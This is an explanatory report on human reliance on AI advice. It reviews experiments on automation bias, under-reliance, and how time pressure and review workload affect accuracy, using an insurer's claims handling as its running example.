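### How accurate AI must be before it helps

The chatbot was wrong half the time because the researchers wanted to study its mistakes, and few employers would buy such a tool. The results can still give a rough idea of what would happen with a better one. If *p* is the share of problems on which the AI is right, the accuracy of people with access to it is:

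71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

People without AI got 45.8% right. Right advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14, a total difference of 39.5 points. On these figures, access to AI raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time (14.3 ÷ 39.5). The threshold is low because the gain from right advice was larger than the loss from wrong advice.

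| AI is right | People without AI | People free to consult AI | Accepting every AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 45.8% | 51.3% | 50% |
| 75% | 45.8% | 61.1% | 75% |
| 95% | 45.8% | 69.0% | 95% |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would be right only about 69% of the time. That is much better than they do alone, but 26 percentage points worse than if they had copied every answer. Once the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, copying every answer would be more accurate than what these participants did.

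The same data also show under-reliance, mostly because people didn't ask the chatbot. People got 29% of the problems wrong even when the chatbot was right. About 4 of those 29 points came from people who read the right answer and rejected it. The other 25 came from people who never opened the chat, and who were right about as often as those without AI. Some of them may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves, which is reasonable in a laboratory but would be a poor reason to skip the chatbot when a claimant is waiting for money.

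All of these figures hold only if people use the AI in the same way however accurate it is, which is unlikely. People who noticed that an AI was nearly always right would probably consult it more often and reject less of its advice. They would then gain more from its right answers and lose more from its wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, the gains would outweigh the losses, so 69% is probably too low for experienced users.

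The 36% threshold also does not apply to work that people already do well. Suppose a handler gets 85% of claims right alone, 95% when the software is right and 60% when it is wrong. The software would have to be right more than 71% of the time (25 ÷ 35) to help. A deployer needs all three figures for its own staff to calculate its threshold.

### Advice that stops people from saying "I don't know"

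The claims handler can also pass a claim to an investigator, but Shaw and Nave did not measure a comparable option in their study. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro reported five experiments in which people could always decline to answer. They asked 3,132 participants six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI would nearly always be wrong.

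The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the versions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No money, without AI | No money, with AI | Money, without AI | Money, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prewritten wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
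| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders of the money before each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

AI access nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version, including the one in which people had not asked for advice. In the second experiment, without money at stake, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and 10% with it. Their average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

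It can be reasonable to decline less often after receiving an answer, because the answer provides more information. If a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. The participants' mistake was to trust the AI on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. Since accuracy fell, some of them must also have given up answers they would have got right.

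Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked for advice less often (in the second experiment, 4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44) and got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. This was still well below the 33% that people paid for accuracy got right without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a model that failed at these questions, so the study does not measure how often AI misleads people in general. Several newer models they tried all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. An insurer could still have the same problem if its software always recommends paying or refusing and never flags a file as unclear. Fewer claims would reach the investigators, and the insurer might wrongly conclude that the software had made the difficult claims easier.

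### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Volunteers answering puzzles may be less careful than professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

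Three doctors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (margin of error 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with flawed advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those with error-free advice. The reasoning scores average all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores there by about 28 points.

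*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. They did so voluntarily, so the result does not depend on an employer requiring AI use. The training evidently did not protect them fully, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better without the flawed advice.

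Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. In a breast cancer screening study published in July 2026, ten readers examined mammograms (X-rays of the breast) without AI and again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, among the cancers the software failed to mark, the typical reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it.

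False alarms did not reduce accuracy in this way. When the software wrongly marked healthy patients' scans, readers correctly judged the patients healthy more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). One explanation is that readers can examine and dismiss a specific mark, but have no prompt to look again at an unmarked cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancer cases slightly less intensively with AI (0.44 fixations per second) than without it (0.47). That difference seems too small to explain the large fall in detection, so readers may have looked at some cancers and dismissed them.

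The study had few readers, and the researchers selected the 60 cases so that the software was wrong in 28 of them. The results show what happens when AI is wrong. A screening programme would also need to count the cancers that readers find because AI marked them.

### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from real patients. In some cases, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

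The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions with a radiologist's own reading in the best possible way would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and it made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

The radiologists' estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions, so they did not ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes. One was giving the AI too little weight. On a scale where 1 is full weight, radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

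For example, a radiologist might put the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, before the AI provides new evidence strong enough to multiply those odds by ten. If the radiologist gave full weight to both the initial estimate and the AI's evidence, the odds would become 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. In the researchers' model, the weights are exponents, 0.88 for the initial estimate and 0.26 for the AI's evidence, so the odds become 10^0.26 × 0.25^0.88, or about 0.54 to 1. The radiologist's estimate rises to only about 35%.

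Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent second opinion. Both assess the same X-ray, so a faint shadow may raise both the AI's and the radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease. If the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, the AI's higher estimate adds little, and raising their own estimate again counts the same evidence twice. According to the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight would only reduce its benefit, but double counting can make a radiologist do worse than with no AI at all.

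This matches the changes in accuracy. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that the patient did not have the disease, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. These gains and losses cancelled out. Results also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would be better to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless people can learn to use the predictions properly.

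The software dates from 2019. If its successor were more accurate, under-reliance would do more harm. Other evidence also suggests that specialists give AI too little weight. For example, *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025) found persistent under-reliance in a study of prostate scans.

Physicians have also ignored good advice from language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, found that access to a model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources. In the Pakistan trial, where physicians followed the model too readily, Qazi and colleagues planted errors and measured the harm, whereas Goh and colleagues left the model's answers unaltered and measured how much physicians gained. The two results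 are compatible, because a physician who accepts about half of all advice, good and bad, would do poorly in both trials.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the chest X-ray study, described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

### Why people misjudge advice

People often decide whether to trust AI using signals that have little to do with whether it is right. In the used-car experiment, the AI assessed each car's photos and technical specifications separately before combining the two assessments. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the combined advice more often, but seeing a disagreement did not change what they decided. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

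The question-answering teams made a similar mistake. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answers more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. An insurer that buys a second AI to check the first should therefore expect its staff to be even less likely to catch mistakes that both make.

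Explanations can also help people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice. *Explain To Decide* reports that Schemmer and colleagues found explanations changed how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct AI advice (relative AI reliance), but had no significant effect on how often people who were initially right rejected wrong advice (relative self-reliance). In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy but made people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. When an AI is right three times out of four, following it more often raises accuracy even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

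### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers, that measured how well people, AI and the two together did on the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

People and AI working together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. According to MIT Sloan, the combination did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Most of an insurer's claims work involves making decisions.

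These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them can have used anything like a current language model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) is a newer analysis of the same 74 papers, so it has the same limitation. It examines whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case.

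Berger and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how much better or worse a person and an AI did together than the better of the two did alone. The average was −0.17 in studies without such feedback and +0.12 in studies with it. This difference is tentative because its margin of error just includes zero. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations, the average was −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it, though only 24 results had both explanations and feedback.

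None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is plausible, because people who never learn the right answer cannot learn which explanations to trust. If feedback does explain the pattern, Vaccaro and colleagues' average may be too pessimistic about workers who quickly learn how their decisions turned out. It may be about right for the claims handler, who hears about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals and probably never hears about a wrong payment.

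### What changes as AI becomes more accurate

More accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but people may check it less and miss more of the mistakes that remain. Berger and colleagues found some evidence that people adapt in this way. In three studies with detailed enough data, participants learned over time to follow an AI that outperformed them, if they had information to learn from.

An experiment by Dratsch and others, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that even experienced professionals often follow wrong AI advice. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced,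 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much those suggestions added to their deference.

If the software improves, people can check it less and still let fewer mistakes through. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong on 10 claims in 100 and the handler catches 4 of the mistakes, so 6 get through. A new version is wrong on only 2 claims in 100, and the handler stops checking altogether. Now 2 mistakes get through, so the claimants are better off even though the handler no longer catches any.

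A small improvement is more dangerous. If the new version is wrong on 8 claims in 100 and the handler relaxes enough to catch only 1, 7 mistakes get through instead of 6. The new version can let through more mistakes than the old one only if it makes more mistakes in total than used to get past the handler. A deployer that knows how many mistakes get through now can therefore work out how accurate the software must be to run safely without checks.

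This reasoning relies on the assumptions that all mistakes are equally serious and that the work stays the same. Both may be wrong. The remaining mistakes may be on unusual claims, where the handler's knowledge would have been most valuable and an error is most expensive. Employers also tend to give better software more work. An insurer that trusted the old version with 1,000 claims a month had 100 mistakes to catch. If it trusts the new version with 10,000 claims a month, it has 200, and a handler would have to read 50 files on average to find one.

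## Whether time pressure makes people follow AI's mistakes

Experiments strongly support the claim that time pressure makes people less accurate. In some settings it also makes them follow AI more often, but results conflict on whether it makes them follow AI more often when the AI is wrong. A claims handler with eight minutes for a file that needs twenty, for example, will probably make more mistakes, but not necessarily by copying the software.

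Suppose the insurer's software is right on 90 claims in 100, and every claim should be either paid or refused. With plenty of time, the handler accepts 80 of the 90 right recommendations and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, making 15 errors. In a hurry, the handler accepts 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, copying more of the software's mistakes but making only 10 errors. A colleague who gets the same results with plenty of time skims files and guesses when hurried, accepting 70 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones. The colleague now makes 25 errors but copies no more of the software's mistakes than before.

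### Accuracy without AI

Time limits can greatly reduce the accuracy of trained people working alone. *The PERFORM Study* compared language models with residents, doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology. The residents answered 73.2% of questions about clinical cases correctly with no time limit and 49.6% with one. Some of the drop came from harder questions in the timed set, because the language models' scores also fell, from 76.9% to 67.5%. Adjusting for the models' proportional drop raises the residents' timed score to 56.5%, still about 17 points below their untimed score.

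Most experiments on AI advice that include an unaided group show a similar loss. Their results vary much more when people can see the AI's recommendation.

### Early experiments with automated aids

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people use an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone mission. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

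Time pressure can help, because people with time to spare often reject good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a study by Rice and Keller in which operators without time pressure tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Operators under time pressure tended to follow the aid's advice and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 paper's own experiment found that this benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find. Because the deadline helped by making operators less likely to ignore a highly accurate aid, an employer needs to know how accurate its software is before it sets a quota.

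Later work on luggage screening was less encouraging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rieger and Manzey as a case where people relied less on automation when time was short. Participants in that study's two experiments had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In one experiment, an automated aid gave its advice before participants looked at the image, and the shorter time reduced performance with or without the aid. In the other, the aid gave its advice after they had looked, and the shorter time reduced performance only among people working without the aid.

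Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either luggage experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The difference between the two experiments' results suggests that the order of advice matters, but other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgment

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision. They expected the recommendation to act as an anchor, a starting point that people need effort to move away from. Someone in a hurry may stop adjusting too soon and end up close to the recommendation. People who decide first start from their own judgment instead.

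Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best answer earned half a point. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes with or without on-screen timers. The timers suggested a limit of 60 seconds per alien but did not enforce it.

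In the table, over-reliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

| Group | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
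| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when people saw the AI's advice before answering, but the increase was smaller and could easily have been chance when they answered first. This is the best evidence that hurry makes people follow bad advice. However, time pressure lowered scores by only 0.03 in both groups with AI, compared with 0.15 among people without it. Half of the recommendations that counted towards over-reliance were for medicines that worked, and a person with many aliens to treat may sensibly settle for one of those.

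People also took longer when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. At the speeds in the table, a person under time pressure would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first, and about 22 if they answered first. An insurer that makes its handlers decide before they see the recommendation could therefore lose about a quarter of its output, unless it also accepts lower-quality work.

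An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, did not find a significant increase in over-reliance under time pressure. When the advice came first, over-reliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked under a timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which made the two kinds of block more alike. If employees do the same, lowering their quota may not make them check carefully again straight away.

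The effect of time pressure may also depend on which part of the work an employer cuts short. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others in which people answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Having less time before the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on AI, while having less time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than rethinking it. A handler who decides first and then has only seconds to look at the recommendation may therefore ignore good advice.

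### When the evidence disappears or the advice comes with an argument

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system and then answered again. They knew the system was right on 92.3% of the pairs.

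The system improved people's accuracy most when they had the least time to look at the faces. Some of this improvement is to be expected, because people who had only glimpsed a face made more mistakes for the system to correct. They could have gained more even if people followed the advice equally often however long they had looked. The photographs also disappeared before the advice arrived, so people couldn't check the advice against them, whereas a claims handler can reopen the file.

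The system's errors reduced accuracy at all three speeds. But it was wrong on only two pairs at each speed, so the experiment was better at measuring how much good advice helped people than at testing whether time pressure made them accept more bad advice. In an earlier experiment with faces that people matched well without help, Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant.

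In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Nikita Haduong and Noah Smith had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. The AI was right on exactly half of the reviews. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final one. Every condition offered a bonus for right answers, but in one condition participants had to answer within 30 seconds to get it.

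Some participants saw only the AI's answer, others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and others read an explanation written by ChatGPT. These explanations always supported the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Among people who read them, the time limit significantly reduced both relative AI reliance (switching to right advice after a wrong first answer) and relative self-reliance (keeping a right first answer despite wrong advice). Both also fell among people who saw highlighted words, but not significantly.

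Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI. Their figures for self-reliance fit this, but relative AI reliance fell, which means that people accepted correct advice less often. The results suggest that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more likely to follow the AI. One participant did report that they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed cases.

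People took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit. With a 30-second limit they took about 20, so they rushed even though the limit was not tight. A clock on a claims handler's screen might therefore cause hurried decisions even if the insurer sets a reasonable quota.

The order can matter for longer work too. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a civic problem. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model for the first third of that time, for the last third, throughout or not at all.

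Zhi and colleagues found that people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when both had 10 minutes, but worse ones when both had 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of people who began alone but did little for the others. The researchers scored essay quality, so their results don't show whether anyone copied the model's mistakes. The results still complicate the management view's remedy of a lower quota, because extra minutes may be wasted if the handler already has a recommendation in view.

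### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Most of these experiments used volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. The main evidence from professionals is an experiment with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. Emely Rosbach and colleagues have analysed it in at least three papers, which together should count as one piece of evidence.

Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They worked alone at first, and two weeks later they estimated the same images with the AI's figure on the screen. For half the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran, and the picture blurred before the countdown ended. Participants could still enter an estimate afterwards.

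*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the experts moved towards the AI's figure, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant difference. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI's figure was 40%, moving by these averages would give a final estimate of 29.8% without the countdown and 31% with it.

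The countdown did not make experts abandon right answers more often. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) classified each estimate by whether it fell above or below 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. They then counted how often experts moved from the right side of this threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it.

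When wrong advice overturned a right answer, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the estimates varied widely, so the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

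The study's design also makes the 19 cases hard to interpret. The 280 cases include those where the AI was right, so 19 out of 280 (about 7%) is not the rate at which experts gave in to wrong advice. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will also sometimes change their answers without seeing any AI advice, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

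The AI still helped on average. The experts' estimates were off by 13.6 points when they worked alone without the countdown, and by 12.2 points when they had both the countdown and the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that more experienced experts moved less towards the AI's figure, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. This fits the idea that workers who doubt their own judgment rely more on AI, although confidence made only a small difference.

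### A time limit that did not increase copying

Shaw and Nave provide the main recent evidence against the claim that time pressure makes people follow wrong advice. Their second experiment reused the trick problems from their first, along with the chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers, but randomly limited 228 of the 485 participants to 30 seconds per problem. The other 257 had no limit. Everyone also worked on one problem without access to the chatbot.

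| | No timer | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the problem without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on problems with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Opened the chat when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% |

In one experiment, time pressure reduced accuracy by 13 points when AI was available. People under time pressure followed less of the chatbot's right advice, but they did not follow more of its wrong advice or consult it more often. The difference between the effects on right and wrong advice could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that time pressure made people less selective about which advice they followed.

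It does not rule out an increase in copying either, because Shaw and Nave counted a problem as wrong if time ran out. Some people may have opened the chat but not answered in time. If these cases also counted as not following the advice, they would lower both rates in the last two rows. Suppose they explain the whole fall in following right advice, which would mean that about 16% of these attempts went unanswered. If as many went unanswered when the advice was wrong, people who did answer would have followed about 86% of the wrong advice, compared with 74.6% without a timer. This is an extreme case, but it shows why an experiment should report unanswered problems separately.

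There was also limited room for an increase, because people without a timer already followed three-quarters of the wrong advice they read. This suggests that lack of time was not their main reason for accepting it. Employers whose staff currently check advice carefully can't take reassurance from this, because those staff might stop if their quota rose.

### How accurate AI must be to help people in a hurry

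AI can become more useful under time pressure even if people get no better at judging its advice, because they do worse without it. Shaw and Nave looked separately at the 315 people who opened the chat on at least two problems. Without a timer, they got 80.0% right when the AI was set to be right and 20.4% when it was set to be wrong. With 30 seconds, they got 71.3% and 12.1% respectively.

The break-even point, calculated as for the first experiment, is the loss from wrong advice divided by the gap between accuracy with right and with wrong advice:

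- Without a timer: (46.9 − 20.4) ÷ (80.0 − 20.4) = 26.5 ÷ 59.6, or about 44%.
- With 30 seconds: (32.6 − 12.1) ÷ (71.3 − 12.1) = 20.5 ÷ 59.2, or about 35%.

The threshold falls because the timer cut accuracy by about 14 points for people working without AI but by only 8 or 9 points for frequent users, whether the AI was right or wrong. The benefit view predicts this. A chatbot that is right 40% of the time would slightly lower accuracy for people with unlimited time and slightly raise it for people with 30 seconds.

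However, these users chose to use the chatbot often. The unaided figures come from everyone in the experiment, including people who seldom opened the chat, and those people scored slightly above average on their own when there was no timer. The frequent users might therefore have scored lower than 46.9% without AI. If they would have scored 40%, their threshold without a timer would be about 33%, not 44%. They also trusted AI more than the others did. For both reasons, the thresholds are weak evidence about an office where everyone must use the chatbot.

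A low threshold also does not justify a tight deadline, because frequent users did better with unlimited time than with 30 seconds, even when the AI was right. If an employer speeds up the work, its software may become more valuable even though its decisions get worse.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the experiments that separate reliance on AI in general from reliance on its mistakes, or come close to doing so.

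| Experiment | Task | When people saw the advice | Effect of hurry on following AI | Effect of hurry on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | Alien medicines | First | Not measured separately | Clear increase, including second-best advice |
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | Alien medicines | After their own answer | Not measured separately | Slight increase, could be chance |
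| Haduong and Smith | Hotel reviews | After their own answer | Took less right advice, clearest with written explanations | Increase, clearest with written explanations |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour cells | First, two weeks after an unaided estimate | Small increase | No more right answers overturned |
| Shaw and Nave | Trick problems | When they asked for it | No increase | No increase, but unanswered problems may hide one |

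One likely reason the studies disagree is that following the AI saved time in only some of them. In the alien and tumour-cell experiments, the recommendation was already on the screen, so accepting it was the quickest way to finish. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, ask a question and read the reply within their 30 seconds, so the timer made the AI harder to use. The claims handler's software shows its recommendation automatically, so the alien and tumour-cell experiments are the closer comparison.

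Whether advice comes before or after a person's own answer may matter for the same reason. Someone who has already answered can save time by keeping that answer, whether or not it is right. Bainbridge observed that operators overrode a computer more often when they were busy, which would make sense if overriding it was quicker than working out what it was doing.

The AI's reliability affects the results of following it more directly than it affects how often people follow it. Deferring to the AI more often helps when it is right in 92% of cases but can hurt when it is right in half. An experimenter who measures only the accuracy of people's decisions could therefore conclude that time pressure improves their use of AI in one study and worsens it in another, even though people behaved the same way in both.

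The experiments also imposed time pressure in different ways. Hua and colleagues took the evidence away, Swaroop and colleagues displayed a target that people could ignore, and Haduong and Smith withdrew a bonus. None of these closely resembles a quota. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting rather than from a countdown on each. Someone with a daily quota can spend 20 minutes on a difficult file and save time on easy ones, which may protect accuracy if they can tell which files are difficult.

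Together, these results leave little doubt that time pressure usually lowers accuracy, though good AI can reduce the loss. The evidence that people follow AI more under time pressure is moderate when the advice is already in view and weak when they have to ask for it. It is still unclear whether they follow more of its mistakes. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites several of the experiments above as part of "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools, and uses this to test a new measure of reliance. The measure passes if programmers with one hour for a task score higher than those with four. If time pressure does not always increase reliance, a valid measure could fail that test.

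### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use professionals doing their normal work. The insurer could take closed claims whose right answers it knows and randomly assign each handler a quota of 24 or 60 a day. Within each quota, some handlers would see the software's recommendation first, some would decide before seeing it and some would work without it. Each handler should keep the same quota throughout, because people may keep hurrying after a high quota is lowered. The insurer would report separately how often handlers accepted right advice, how often they accepted wrong advice and how many claims they left unfinished.

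The unaided group would show how many of the same errors handlers make without advice, and so how many errors the advice caused at each quota.

The experiment would also have to be large, because good software makes few mistakes for people to follow. Suppose handlers with enough time accept 40% of wrong recommendations, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% under time pressure. It would need about 385 wrong recommendations in each group, with one group for each combination of quota and order of advice. If the software is wrong on 5% of claims and each handler decides 60, each handler sees three wrong recommendations, so each group needs about 130 handlers. It would need more if some handlers are consistently more trusting than others. The insurer could use fewer people by including more claims that the software gets wrong, but handlers might notice and become more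 suspicious than they are at work.

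## Whether staff have time to check what AI produces

In most workplaces, time pressure comes from the volume of work. If AI lets people produce twice as much and the number of people checking stays the same, they have half as much time for each item. The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose programmers doubled their output. Each change received less human review, but the share of changes that staff later undid did not rise.

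### How missed errors grow with volume

Suppose an insurer's reviewers have 1,000 minutes a day to check letters that claims handlers draft with AI, and 5% of the letters contain an error. If a reviewer spends *t* minutes on a faulty letter, the chance of catching the error is 1 − exp(−*t*/5), so each extra minute helps less than the one before. Reviewers catch 63% of errors if they spend five minutes on each faulty letter, 86% if they spend ten and 98% if they spend twenty.

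With 100 letters a day, reviewers can spend ten minutes on each. Five letters contain an error, and the reviewers miss about 0.7 of them on an average day. With 200 letters, they have five minutes for each and miss about 3.7 of the ten errors, so more than five times as many errors reach customers.

| Letters a day | Total review time (minutes) | Minutes per letter | Letters with an error | Errors missed |
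|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 5% | 3.7 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 2,700 | 13.5 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.9% | 0.7 |

Doubling the review staff keeps the risk per letter the same, but twice as many errors get through. To hold the total at 0.7 errors, the insurer would need 2.7 times as much review time, or an AI that makes errors in 0.9% of letters. If the insurer cares only about the risk per letter, an error rate of 1.8% would be low enough.

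Reviewers do not have to divide their time equally, but skipping some checks is sensible only when they know where the errors are likely to be. If they can pick out 100 letters that contain nine of the ten errors, they can spend ten minutes on each, ignore the rest and miss only 2.2 errors. If they pick the 100 at random, they miss 5.7, which is worse than skimming everything.

The formula is an assumption. Real reviewers may spot a wrong name in seconds and still miss a subtle legal mistake after an hour. But people in experiments generally miss more errors when they are hurried, and any task where this happens will show a similar pattern.

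### Why workers skip checks that are worth doing

Even when staff have time to check, they may have little reason to if the benefit goes to their employer. Suppose a thorough check of an insurance claim costs the insurer £20 in a handler's time. The software makes an error in 5% of claims, the check catches 80% of those errors, and each error would cost the insurer £2,000. Each check then saves £80 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000), so the insurer gains £60 after paying for the handler's time.

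The handler gets none of that £60. Each check leaves less time to close other claims, so handlers who check will look less productive if the insurer judges them on how many claims they close, and earn less if it pays them per claim. Under either rule, it is sensible for a handler to skip the check.

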